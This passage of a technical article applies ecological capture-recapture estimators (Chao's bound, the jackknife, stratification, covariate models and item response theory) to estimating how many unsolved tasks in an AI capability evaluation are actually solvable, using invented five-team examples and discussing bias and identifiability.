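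For the example, the estimate is 42 + 0.8 × 100 / 8 = 52 solvable tasks. For two teams with equal scores, the formula gives the same answer as Lincoln-Petersen.

The formula gives a lower bound, because the unsolved tasks are probably harder than the singletons. If the odds for the unsolved tasks were 0.1 instead of 0.2, there would be 20 of them instead of 10. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove that the expected number of missed items is at least what the formula gives for the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons. The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the chances of zero, one and two detections. It holds for any mixture of difficulties if the searches are independent and each item has the same chance of detection in every search. Estimates from actual counts can still be too high by chance.

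The formula is close to exact if the missed tasks are about as hard to solve as the singletons, the tasks that exactly one team solved. Differences in difficulty among the easy tasks matter little, because easy tasks hardly affect the counts that the formula uses. For example, if each of five teams has a 90% chance of solving a task, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that exactly one succeeds is about 1 in 2,000. If the list had 50 more tasks that every team solved, Chao's estimate of the headroom would still be 10. Singletons give the best available evidence about tasks on which all five teams would fail, because four teams failed on each of them.

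Chao and Colwell describe an extension that uses the numbers of tasks with three and four solvers to raise the lower bound. In the example, it raises the estimate only from 52 to 52.5.

The original formula, from Chao (1987), *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, lacks the factor (m − 1) / m and would give 54.5. It uses an approximation suited to many trapping sessions and small capture probabilities. Chao warned that the method fails when average capture probabilities are large, and that it gives only a lower bound when much of the information comes from animals caught three or more times. In the example, 28 of the 42 tasks were each solved by three or more teams. The newer formula still gives a valid lower bound in this situation, but the true total could be well above it.

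When there are few doubletons, dividing by Q2 tends to make the estimate too high, for the same reason that a small overlap does with two teams. The bias-corrected form is

N = S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q1 × (Q1 − 1) / (2 × (Q2 + 1))

The bias-corrected form gives 42 + 0.8 × 90 / 10 = 49.2 for the example. The software function documented in Frerebeau's *Chao2 Estimator* offers this correction but does not apply it by default, so evaluators should state which form they used. In the example, which has 4 doubletons, applying the correction lowers the estimated headroom from 10 tasks to about 7.

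### The jackknife

The jackknife estimates the number of solvable tasks that no team solved, based on how many solved tasks would be lost if there were one team fewer. Leaving out a team removes the tasks that only that team solved. In the example, five teams solved 42 tasks, 10 of which were singletons, so leaving out one team removes 2 tasks on average and leaves 40.

The first-order jackknife assumes that the shortfall from the true total is proportional to 1 / m. Under that assumption the shortfall is c / 4 with four teams and c / 5 with five, for some number c. The difference between them is c / 20, which must equal the 2 tasks that the fifth team added. So c is 40, the shortfall with five teams is 8, and the estimated total is 50. In general:

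N = S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q1

Burnham and Overton developed this family of estimators in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978). Higher-order estimators assume a more complicated relation between the shortfall and the number of teams, and also use the counts of tasks with two solvers, three solvers and so on. In the example, the second-order estimate is 54 and the third-order estimate is 57, but the standard error grows from 3.8 at first order to 5.7 at second and 7.1 at third. To choose an order, Burnham and Overton test whether each step up makes a statistically significant difference to the estimate, and Otis and colleagues use the same procedure.

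The first-order jackknife's estimate of the headroom is always smaller than the number of singletons. Chao found that the jackknife usually underestimates a population in which many animals have very small capture probabilities. It does better when many animals appear many times, and the estimators also tend to agree more in that case than when most items appear only once. In a worked example from Wang and colleagues, six samples of reports contain 12 bugs, 7 of which appear in only one sample and 2 in two. The first-order jackknife gives a total of 18, Chao's formula gives 22, and the method that Wang and colleagues demonstrate, which allows both bugs and testers to differ, gives 24.

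### Small counts and few teams

Chao's estimate for the invented example depends on 14 of the 100 tasks, the 10 singletons and 4 doubletons, so changing one entry in the solve matrix can move it noticeably. If an audit shows that one of the two solves on a doubleton was false, the task becomes a singleton and the estimate rises from 52 to 58. If the audit instead finds that a second team solved one of the singletons, the estimate falls to 48.

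The original formula divides by zero when there are no doubletons. The bias-corrected form still works, but its results are hardly usable. Suppose one of the two teams that solved each doubleton had failed. There would be 14 singletons and no doubletons, and the estimate would be 42 + 0.8 × 14 × 13 / 2 = 115 on a list of 100 tasks. The evaluator should cap that at 100, or lower if some unsolved tasks are known to be broken. The cap does not make the estimate more accurate, and the evaluator can conclude only that the data do not rule out any number of solvable tasks among the 58 unsolved tasks.

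At the opposite extreme, when there are no singletons, both Chao's formula and the first-order jackknife give a headroom of zero. The teams may have solved everything solvable, but they may also have shared their solutions before the close, in which case solvable tasks could remain.

Having fewer teams causes further problems. The next table shows the results the evaluator could expect with only two, three or four of the five teams. The number solved is an average over every possible choice of teams, and the estimates come from putting the average counts into the formulas.

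| Teams | Tasks solved | Equal-probability model | Chao | First-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 52.0 | 50.0 |

With three teams, Chao's estimate is 40.5, which is again lower than the number of tasks the five teams together have solved. Chao recommends at least five samples, as do Otis and colleagues for their own methods, and the example has exactly five. Every estimate in the table also rises with each added team, which is a reason to doubt the five-team estimates. Adding teams should make a good estimate more precise without moving it steadily in one direction. A sixth team could well raise the estimates again.

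### Confidence intervals

Chao's estimate also comes with a formula for its variance. With r = Q1 / Q2 and a = (m − 1) / m, it is

variance = Q2 × (a² × r⁴ / 4 + a² × r³ + a × r² / 2)

For the example, r is 2.5 and a is 0.8, so the variance is 4 × (6.25 + 10 + 2.5) = 75 and the standard error is 8.7. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 52 gives an interval from 35 to 69. The lower end is impossible, because the teams have already solved 42 tasks. Otis and colleagues had the same problem with their marbles, where the interval began at 97 although they had drawn 98 different marbles.

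Chao's interval, which uses a suggestion from Burnham, avoids this by working with the logarithm of the headroom. It divides and multiplies the estimated headroom by a factor R instead of subtracting and adding the same amount:

R = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance / headroom²))

With a variance of 75 and a headroom of 10, R is 4.33. The headroom therefore lies between 10 / 4.33 = 2.3 and 10 × 4.33 = 43.3, and the solvable total lies between 44 and 85. Anywhere from 2 to 43 of the 58 unsolved tasks could be solvable, so quoting the estimate of 52 alone would suggest far more precision than the data support. The upper limit for the total is also sensitive to single entries, and would be 112, more than the number of tasks on the list, after the audit that turned one doubleton into a singleton.

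In Chao's simulations, the percentage of these intervals that contained the true total was always closer to 95% than the percentage of symmetrical intervals that did. But the interval allows only for chance variation, not for the estimate's tendency to be too low, and this tendency can make the interval miss the true total more often as data increase. One simulated population had 200 animals with capture probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. With five trapping sessions, the average estimate was 184, and 89% of the intervals contained the true total. With ten sessions, the standard error was less than half as large, but the average estimate was 173, so only 73% of the intervals contained the true total.

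Jackknife intervals can be much worse. Otis and colleagues simulated populations of animals that differed in how easily they could be caught, and the jackknife's 95% intervals contained the true number between 0% and 87% of the time, depending on the population. The jackknife's smaller standard error in the example, 3.8 compared with 8.7 for Chao's estimate, is therefore not a reason to prefer it.

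### Resampling tasks or teams

The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. The evaluator creates many artificial data sets by drawing items from the real one with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the estimate for each data set and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a solve matrix the items can be either tasks or teams, and resampling tasks measures a different kind of uncertainty from resampling teams.

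Resampling tasks means drawing 100 rows from the matrix, including the rows of zeros, while keeping the same five teams. This shows how the estimate might have varied if the list had contained other tasks of the same kinds. The number of singletons typically varies by about 3 either way and the number of doubletons by about 2. With the bias-corrected formula, a resample with 13 singletons and 2 doubletons gives a headroom of 21, and one with 7 singletons and 6 doubletons gives 2. About 2% of the resamples have no doubletons, so the evaluator should use the bias-corrected form throughout. The number of solved tasks also changes between resamples, but it is known to be 42 on the real list, so the evaluator can take only the headroom from each resample and add it to 42.

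Chao's variance formula likewise treats the tasks as a random sample. Neither method accounts for the possibility that five other teams would have brought different tools and ideas. This is often the larger uncertainty for an evaluator who has a fixed list of tasks and wants to know what other teams might solve.

Resampling teams means drawing five columns with replacement and keeping all 100 tasks. An interval taken directly from these resamples would be far too low, because 96% of them contain at least one team twice, and a team always agrees perfectly with its own copy. Duplicating a team turns its singletons into doubletons, and omitting a team removes its singletons from the solved tasks. In the example, the average resample has 38.3 solved tasks, 5.7 singletons and 5.4 doubletons. With those averages, Chao's formula gives a total of 41, one less than the number of tasks that the real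 teams solved.

A simulation avoids the duplicates. The evaluator assumes a solve probability for each of 52 solvable tasks, then repeatedly generates results for five new teams and recalculates the estimate. The probabilities for the 10 unsolved tasks are guesses, though, and the simulation can't test them.

With so few teams, it is safer to leave out each team in turn and publish the five estimates next to Chao's interval. In the example, the five estimates would average about 46. If one is far from the rest, the estimated headroom depends heavily on the team left out, and the evaluator should recheck that team's singletons.

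## How unequal task difficulty biases the estimate

The five-team example is invented, so the estimates can be compared with the true number of solvable tasks, which is 60 out of 100. Each team, working independently, has an 80% chance of solving each of 30 easy tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 30 hard ones. No team can solve the other 40. The numbers of tasks solved by exactly one team, exactly two and so on are the averages for five such teams, rounded to whole tasks.

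The teams solve 42 of the 60 solvable tasks, so the headroom is 18. Nearly all of these 18 are hard tasks, because all five teams miss a given hard task 59% of the time and a given easy task about one time in 3,000. Every estimate from these results is below 60, ranging from about 36 with two teams to 57 with the third-order jackknife. The estimates are too low because of *heterogeneity*, which means that tasks differ in their solve probability.

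### Two teams that find the same tasks hard

The size of the error with two teams follows from a short calculation. Suppose the first team solves task i with probability p_i and the second with probability q_i. If the teams work independently, both solve the task with probability p_i × q_i, so the expected overlap is N times the average of p_i × q_i over the solvable tasks. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when tasks that are easy for one team tend to be easy for the other. Writing p and q for the two averages:

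expected overlap = N × (p × q + covariance)

The expected scores are N × p and N × q. Putting all three expected values into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

estimate = N / (1 + covariance / (p × q))

With many tasks and a reasonably large overlap, an actual estimate will be close to this value. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. Shared hints have the same effect, and two teams' results can't show which is the cause. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, states that two lists cannot determine a population's size without some assumption about the dependence between them.

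If the two teams have the same chance on every task, the covariance is just the variance of the solve probability. The estimate then tends to

N / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the solve probability divided by its mean. In the example the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.35, so CV² is about 0.6 and the estimate is 60 / 1.6, or about 37. (The earlier figure of 36 came from rounding the expected overlap of 19.5 up to 20.)

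The error arises because most of the second team's 27 solves are easy tasks, on average 24 easy and 3 hard. The first team solves 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so it solves an average of 19.5 of these 27. This gives an estimate that the first team solves 72% of all solvable tasks, when it actually solves 45%.

Moderate differences in difficulty bias the estimate much less. If half the tasks had a solve probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.3, the mean would still be 0.45, but the estimate would be 54. At the other extreme, if every task were either almost certain or almost impossible to be solved by both teams, they would solve nearly the same tasks, and the estimate would be barely higher than a single team's score.

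The bias also depends on how much the teams agree about which tasks are hard. The covariance divided by p × q equals the correlation between the teams' solve probabilities multiplied by the coefficient of variation of each team's probabilities. With the spread of difficulty in the example, a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1 would give an estimate of 46, and a correlation of zero would give the true value of 60.

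### Two specialists

The correlation can also be negative. Suppose 30 of the 60 solvable tasks are about cryptography and 30 are about web attacks. One team has an 80% chance of solving each cryptography task and a 10% chance of solving each web task, and the other team has the reverse. Each team still solves 27 tasks on average. The chance that both solve any given task is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, so the expected overlap is only 4.8 tasks. The estimate is therefore 27 × 27 / 4.8, or about 152, although the true total is 60.

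On a list of 100 tasks, the evaluator can see that an estimate of 152 solvable tasks is wrong, but capping it at 100 still leaves it far too high. The specialists have solved about 49 tasks between them, so the capped estimate gives a headroom of 51 when the true headroom is 11. On a list of 500 tasks, an estimate of 152 would not look suspicious.

Ecologists generally expect unequal capture probabilities to make their estimates too low, which is reasonable when the same shy animals avoid every trap. But the estimate can also be too high when teams are good at different tasks. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal capture probabilities can bias an estimate "in arbitrary ways". For example, two teams with 27 expected solves each on the same 60 tasks lead to an estimate of 37 if they have the same strengths and 152 if they have opposite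 ones.

### Why Chao's formula gives a lower bound

Chao's formula has a more predictable error, provided that each task is equally hard for every team. The proof starts from the relations between the chances of no solver, one solver and two. Let w be the chance that all m teams miss a task, and o the odds that a team solves it, p / (1 − p). The chance that exactly one team solves it is m × o × w, and the chance that exactly two do is m(m − 1)/2 × o² × w. Adding these up over all the solvable tasks gives the expected numbers with no solver, one and two:

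E(Q0) = sum of w

E(Q1) = m × sum of (o × w)

E(Q2) = m(m − 1)/2 × sum of (o² × w)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that

(sum of o × w)² ≤ (sum of w) × (sum of o² × w)

This is the familiar fact that the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares, with each task weighted by its chance of being missed. Replacing the three sums with expected counts and rearranging gives

E(Q0) ≥ ((m − 1) / m) × E(Q1)² / (2 × E(Q2))

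The right-hand side is Chao's estimate of the headroom, with expected counts in place of observed ones. The two sides are equal only if all solvable tasks have the same odds. Otherwise, Chao's estimate tends to the true headroom divided by 1 + C², where C is the coefficient of variation of the odds under the same weighting. The error has the same form as the two-team error, but easy tasks get very little weight here because they are rarely missed by every team.

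In the example, the easy tasks still lower the estimate substantially. Without rounding, the expected headroom is 17.7, but Chao's formula gives 10.8 (10 with the rounded counts). The formula should be close to exact when the missed tasks are about as hard as the singletons, and here the missed tasks and singletons are almost all from the 30 identical hard tasks. But a task with a solve probability of 0.8 has a 5% chance of being solved by exactly two of five teams, so 1.5 of the 3.7 expected doubletons are easy tasks that most teams happened to miss. These extra doubletons make the hard tasks look easier than they are. Without the easy tasks, the formula would give exactly 17.7. If the easy tasks had a solve probability of 0.9, it would give 16.

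Adding teams would remove this error, because an easy task becomes less and less likely to have only two solvers. The expected counts give a total of 58 with six such teams and just under 60 with eight. This is why Chao's estimate rose with each team added to the example.

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, extend Chao's bound to a series of rising bounds. Chao's is exact if there is one level of difficulty, the second is exact for two levels, and so on. They work with a model in which each species can turn up any number of times, but the construction carries over to a solve matrix. For five teams, let a = Q1/5, b = Q2/10, c = Q3/10 and d = Q4/5, where Q3 and Q4 are the numbers of tasks with three and four solvers. The second bound on the headroom is then

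(d × a² − 2 × a × b × c + b³) / (b × d − c²)

Because the example has two levels of difficulty, the second bound gives the true 17.7 when the counts are unrounded. With rounded counts it gives 14.5, which is still closer than Chao's 10. But the higher bounds are more sensitive to chance. If an audit turned one doubleton into a singleton, Chao's estimate of the headroom would rise from 10 to 16, while the second bound would rise from 14.5 to 30.

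### When the lower bound fails

The proof requires the teams to work independently and all teams to have the same chance of solving any given task. Differences in skill between teams can turn the lower bound into an overestimate. Suppose 100 solvable tasks are equally hard, four teams have a 10% chance on each, and a fifth has a 50% chance. On average, 33 tasks remain unsolved by any team, but Chao's formula gives 53. The strong team solves many tasks that the weak teams miss, and these singletons inflate the estimate.

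Specialisation has the same effect. Suppose the 60 solvable tasks fall into five fields of 12, and each of five teams specialises in a different field, with a solve probability of 0.8 inside it and 0.1 outside. The teams solve 52 tasks on average, which leaves 8. With 35 singletons and 14.6 doubletons, Chao's formula gives a headroom of 34 and a total of 86. This total is well above the true 60, but it is still possible on a list of 100 tasks, so the length of the list doesn't reveal the error.

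The result depends on how the organiser chose the teams. Chao and Colwell assume that the traps or plots in a study are a random sample of possible ones. If each team's speciality were drawn at random, two teams would often share a field, and every task would have the same 24% chance of being solved by a randomly chosen team. The expected counts would then give the correct headroom. An organiser who recruits one specialist per field will probably get more tasks solved, but can no longer treat Chao's estimate as a lower bound.

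### Similar counts from very different totals

Even when the bound holds, the true total can be far above it. Suppose the five-team example also contains 20 very hard tasks, each with a solve probability of 0.02. These tasks raise the solvable total from 60 to 80 but add only about two singletons. The number of singletons varies by about three from chance alone, so the evaluator couldn't detect the extra tasks. On a longer list, the same two singletons could come from 200 tasks with a solve probability of 0.002, or from 2,000 tasks with 0.0002. The table shows the expected results.

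| Solvable tasks added to the original 60 | Solvable total | Solved by at least one team | Singletons | Doubletons | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 42.3 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 53 |
| 20 with solve probability 0.02 | 80 | 44.2 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 59 |
| 200 with solve probability 0.002 | 260 | 44.3 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 60 |
| 2,000 with solve probability 0.0002 | 2,060 | 44.3 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 60 |

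A quantity is not *identifiable* if different values of it predict the same data, because then no amount of data can determine which value is correct. *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* (Huggins, 2001) concluded that population size is not identifiable when capture probabilities vary, unless the analyst imposes further conditions.

Suppose again that every team has the same probability p of solving a given task, though p varies between tasks. The expected number of tasks with exactly k solvers depends on these probabilities only through the sum of p over all solvable tasks, the sum of p², and so on up to the sum of p to the power m. The counts determine these m sums. The number of solvable tasks is the sum of p to the power zero, since each task adds 1, and that sum is not among them. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability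 in Capture–Recapture Models*, express the same fact in averages. Two distributions of capture probability can predict the same proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on only if the averages of p, p² and the higher powers up to m all differ by the same factor.

William Link, a statistician at the US Geological Survey, gives an exact example in a reply published with that paper. Applied to four elicitation teams, his example compares two cases. In the first, three-quarters of the solvable tasks have a solve probability of 1/4 and the rest have 3/4. In the second, solve probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2, so many are close to zero. In both cases, the expected numbers of tasks with one, two, three and four solvers are in the proportions 28:18:12:7. If the teams have solved 65 tasks in exactly these proportions, the solvable total is about 85 in the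 first case and 128 in the second. The headroom is either 20 or 63, and adding more similar tasks would not help to distinguish the two cases. Chao's formula gives a total of 81, below both.

Both worlds are plausible, and so are Link's other examples. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, warned that reasonable models can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, compares two smooth curves for how the chance of capture varies among animals, over five trapping sessions. One is a beta distribution, and in the other the logarithm of the odds of capture follows a bell curve. Their predicted proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on differ by at most about a tenth of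 a percentage point. Yet for every 100 animals caught, the bell curve implies 83 missed and the beta distribution 156. Chao's formula would give 25, which is a valid but very loose lower bound in both cases.

The same paper describes an irregular curve that predicts exactly the same data as an even spread of capture probabilities between 0 and 1, for any number of sessions up to nine. If the irregular curve were the true one, an analyst who assumed the even spread would estimate the number of missed animals at 70% of its true value with five sessions and 58% with nine. Adding sessions reduces the number of missed animals in both cases, but here it makes the relative error worse.

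Good doubted that anyone could usually estimate the number of species, and thought that statisticians should settle for "an appropriate lower bound". Mao and Lindsay support this view with a proof that, for their model, no method can always produce a finite upper limit and still guarantee 95% confidence for every possible mixture of rare and common species, although a lower limit can have that guarantee. In one of their applications, researchers had found 1,825 active genes by sequencing 2,586 gene fragments, and 1,434 of the genes had appeared only once. Chao's formula gives about 5,900 genes in total, the second bound gives about 7,400, and the 95% lower limit is about 4,400.

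A larger sample does not remove this problem. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one standard way of fitting these models converges to a single value as data accumulate, but that value is the highest lower bound on the total that the data can support, so the true total may be larger.

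Without further assumptions, we can therefore say only that the headroom in the five-team example is at most the 58 unsolved tasks. The expected number of new solves by the next team is much easier to estimate than the total. Adding the 20 very hard tasks increases the total by a third, but the next team's expected new solves rise only from 1.8 to 2.1. With the 2,000 nearly impossible tasks, they are 2.2. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) proves a similar result for repeated draws from a mixture of classes, where the counts almost entirely determine the chance that the next draw belongs to a new class.

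### What a probability floor achieves

Tasks with a one-in-5,000 chance of being solved arguably need not be counted, and a minimum probability of, say, 5% per team would exclude them. Huggins considered a condition of this kind and thought it might be enough to make the total identifiable.

Link showed that it is not. In his counterexample, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught during six sessions, or about 0.9% per session. In one population, per-session capture probabilities are spread evenly from about 0.9% to 76%. In the other, each animal has one of just three capture probabilities. Both populations predict identical data, but for every 100 animals caught, the first has 22 uncaught animals and the second has 15.

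A floor does limit how large the disagreement can be. For a task with solve probability p, the chance that no team solves it is (1 − p) / (m × p) times the chance that exactly one does. This ratio is largest for the hardest tasks. If no solvable task is below the floor f, then

expected headroom ≤ (1 − f) / (m × f) × expected singletons

For five teams and a floor of 5%, the multiplier is 3.8, so the example's 10 singletons give a headroom of at most 38. Chao's lower bound is 10, and the true value of 18 lies between the two bounds. The upper bound also holds when teams differ in skill or specialize in different tasks, as long as they work independently and each team has at least a 5% chance of solving any given solvable task.

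The range depends heavily on the choice of floor. With a floor of 10%, the upper bound is 18, which equals the true value because the hard tasks are exactly at that floor. With a floor of 2%, the upper bound is 98, which exceeds the 58 unsolved tasks, so 58 becomes the limit again. The range also leaves out chance variation. Three more singletons would raise the upper bound at a 5% floor from 38 to 49.

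Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating the number of individuals whose chance of appearing in at least one sample exceeds a threshold, rather than the whole population. With five teams, a 5% floor on each team's chance of solving a task corresponds to a threshold of 23%, the chance that at least one team solves a task at that floor.

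Their formula for the error shows that the hardest tasks make an estimate of the full total less accurate. The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the solve probability of every solved task, which is an unrealistic advantage. Even then, the estimated total in the original 60-task example would typically be wrong by 6.6 tasks. Adding the 20 tasks with a solve probability of 0.02 would raise this error to 15, because the evaluator must infer the number of such tasks from only about two solved ones. If tasks' chances of being solved at least once are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is infinite.

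It can therefore be better to ignore the hardest tasks even when the aim is to estimate the number of all the solvable tasks. If the example contained just five extra tasks, each with a solve probability of 0.002, an evaluator who tried to count them would typically be wrong by 23 tasks. Leaving them out would always miss those five, but the typical error would fall to about 8.

Johndrow and colleagues also offer a way to compare thresholds before choosing one, based on the chance that the teams have solved at least one task from a given group. The group can be any set of tasks above the threshold that makes up at least a tenth of the solvable total. Since the teams in the example have solved 42 tasks, this chance is at least 62% with a threshold of 5% per team, and at least 83% with a threshold of 10%. A higher threshold makes it less likely that the teams have missed a whole class of tasks,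 but it also excludes more of the tasks that the evaluator might care about.

The drawback of this approach is that it excludes tasks that many teams together could solve. Under a 5% floor, the 20 tasks with a solve probability of 0.02 don't count as solvable, so the true total is 60 again. Yet 50 more teams would together solve about 13 of those 20. An evaluator who is worried about many independent attackers therefore needs a lower floor, which gives a much wider range. The excluded tasks also remain in the data, where they contribute two singletons that raise the upper bound at a 5% floor from 38 to 46.

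### What a family of distributions assumes

The other common approach is to assume a shape for the distribution of solve probabilities. Holzmann and colleagues show that this makes the total number of solvable tasks identifiable for several popular families of distributions. Three teams are enough if the probabilities follow a beta distribution. If the probabilities take a limited number of values, the evaluator needs at least twice as many teams as values, so five teams can support two levels of difficulty but not three.

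This works well when the family is right. The invented example has two levels of difficulty and five teams, which is why the second of Mao and Lindsay's bounds equalled the true headroom when calculated from the unrounded counts. An evaluator with real results would not know that there were two levels.

Link replied to Holzmann and colleagues that the data cannot justify the choice of family. In his four-session example, assuming a beta distribution gives a total 50% larger than assuming two levels. Each total is identifiable within its own family, and both models fit the data perfectly. Standard criteria for choosing between models can't help, because they depend on how well each model fits the observed counts. Link thinks analysts usually choose a family for convenience, and that they can be only as confident in the total as they are in that choice.

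Holzmann and colleagues suggest that analysts who don't want to assume a family might prefer a method such as the jackknife. Link objects that the jackknife also makes an assumption, though one that is harder to see. It requires the shortfall from the true total to follow a series in 1/m, 1/m² and so on as the number of teams m grows. No distribution with a limited number of difficulty levels satisfies that condition. In the invented example, nearly all of the shortfall comes from the 30 hard tasks, and each new team reduces it by a tenth. The first-order jackknife assumes that the fifth team reduced the shortfall by a fifth, from 10 tasks to 8, but it actually fell from about 20 to 18.

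Link also shows that when there are many sessions, the jackknife amounts to drawing a polynomial curve through the numbers of animals caught once, twice and so on, and using its value at zero to estimate how many were never caught. That estimate can be sensible if the numbers change smoothly, but the curve contains no information about animals that are almost impossible to catch. Link recommends identifying and measuring what makes some animals harder to catch than others, and including it in the analysis.

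## Modelling difficulty and dependence instead of ignoring them

Link's advice to measure what makes some animals hard to catch is easier to follow with tasks than with animals. An ecologist can weigh only the animals that enter the traps, but an evaluator can read every task on the list, solved or not, and record its subject and how long a person needs to solve it. The simplest way to use this information is to divide the list into groups.

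### Dividing the list into strata

*Stratification* means sorting the tasks into groups (strata), estimating the number of solvable tasks in each group, and adding up the estimates. If all the solvable tasks within each group are equally difficult, heterogeneity no longer biases the estimate.

In the invented example, perfect strata would separate the 30 easy tasks from the 30 hard ones. The 40 unsolvable tasks can go in either group, since they don't affect the estimates. On average, two teams each solve 24 easy tasks and have 19.2 of them in common, which gives an estimate of 24 × 24 / 19.2 = 30. They each solve an average of 3 hard tasks and have 0.3 in common, which gives 3 × 3 / 0.3 = 30. The two estimates add up to 60, the true number of solvable tasks, whereas the pooled results gave 37.

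These are averages, though. In 74% of cases, two actual teams would have no hard task in common, and the formula would divide by zero. Five teams provide more data, as the rounded counts show.

| Stratum | Solved by one team | By two | By three | By four | By five | Chao's headroom | True headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
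| Pooled | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Stratifying raises Chao's estimate of the total from 52 to 62, much closer to 60. But the estimate for the hard tasks depends on only two doubletons, and its standard error is 19.5, compared with 8.7 for the pooled estimate. The 95% interval for the headroom runs from 4 to 99, extending well above the 58 unsolved tasks.

Stratifying also corrects the opposite error, the overestimate that occurs when teams specialize. For the cryptography and web teams, the pooled estimate was 152. Among the 30 cryptography tasks, one team solves 24, the other solves 3, and both solve 2.4, so the estimate is 24 × 3 / 2.4 = 30. The web tasks give another 30, for a total of 60.

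Sorting mistakes can greatly reduce the benefit of grouping tasks by difficulty. If a rater puts 80% of the solvable tasks in the right group, with six easy tasks placed among the hard ones and six hard tasks among the easy ones, the two-team estimate is 38, hardly better than the pooled 37. The six misplaced easy tasks produce almost all the shared solves in the "hard" group, which makes the teams seem to have covered it well. Sorting mistakes affect Chao's estimate less, because easy tasks have little influence on it. With unrounded counts, it rises from 53 to 55.5, about a third of the way to the true total.

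The evaluator should fix the strata before seeing the results, because sorting tasks by how many teams solved them adds no information. All the singletons and doubletons would fall into the same group, and Chao's formula would again give a headroom of 10.

### Predicting solve probability from human time

Splitting tasks into bands treats a 50-minute task and a 70-minute task as different kinds if the boundary is at an hour. A regression avoids this. Huggins in 1989 and Alho in 1990 proposed modelling each animal's chance of capture as a function of *covariates*, which are measured features such as its weight. For tasks, the obvious covariate is the time a person needs, or an expert's difficulty rating:

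log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1 × log(human time)

As Pollock (2002) describes, the standard version fits this curve to the captured animals alone and then corrects for the missing ones. The correction counts each solved task as more than one, according to how likely the teams were to miss it:

N = sum over solved tasks of 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^m)

This is a Horvitz-Thompson estimator. With five teams, a task with a solve probability of 10% has a 41% chance of being solved at least once, so each such solved task counts as 2.44 solvable ones. A solved task with a solve probability of 80% counts as almost exactly one. The five teams in the example solved 30 easy and 12 hard tasks, which gives an estimate of 30 + 12 × 2.44 ≈ 59 solvable tasks.

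That result assumes the evaluator knows the two probabilities. If the evaluator estimates them from the rounded counts, the solve probability of the hard tasks is 7.7% instead of 10%, and the estimated total becomes 66. If one of the ten hard singletons had a second solver, the estimate would be 57.

The method also assumes that tasks differ only in their covariates, which *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* (2013) calls a strong assumption. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a language model, and if all the teams find the same one harder, the estimate will still tend to be too low. A single lucky solve can instead make the estimate too high, since solving a task with a modelled solve probability of 1% adds 20 tasks to the total. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) warns that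 outliers can spoil both the estimate and its confidence interval.

White (2002) found in simulations that Huggins's estimator performs reasonably well when at least 60% of the population has been captured. The teams in the example solved 70% of the solvable tasks, but an evaluator could not check this without knowing how many tasks are solvable.

Missing covariates cause another problem. *Maximum likelihood abundance estimation from capture-recapture data* (2025) notes that covariates are more likely to be missing for animals caught only a few times. Similarly, human completion times are likely to be missing for the hardest tasks, since nobody may have finished them. Leaving those tasks out would remove the ones that matter most for estimating the headroom.

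### Estimating difficulty from the results themselves

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from who solved what. In its two-parameter form, the chance that team j solves task i is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i × (θ_j − b_i)))

where θ_j is the team's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty, and a_i measures how sharply the task separates strong teams from weak ones. A team whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

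Ecologists use nearly the same equation. Coull and Agresti (1999), in *The Use of Mixed Logit Models to Reflect Heterogeneity in Capture-Recapture Studies*, write the log-odds of capture as a term for the animal plus a term for the trapping occasion. With a_i set to 1, the occasion term corresponds to the team's ability, and the animal term to the task's difficulty with the sign reversed. Coull and Agresti assume that the animal terms follow a normal distribution. Link's comparison with a beta distribution showed how much the estimated total can depend on that choice.

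AI researchers usually apply item response theory to models instead of teams. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter form to results from several benchmarks, which covered 51% of the model-task pairs. They then compared the estimated difficulties with human completion times for 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities by the length of task a model can complete. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a human time 2.26 times as long.

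An evaluator could use a relation like this to predict solve probabilities. A task that takes ten times as long would be 2.8 units harder, which divides the odds of success by 17 if a_i is 1. A team that solves 80% of half-hour tasks would then solve about 19% of five-hour tasks. But METR's tasks range from single-step computer operations to AI research problems, and a correlation over such a wide range can be high even if human time is a poor predictor of relative difficulty among tasks of similar length.

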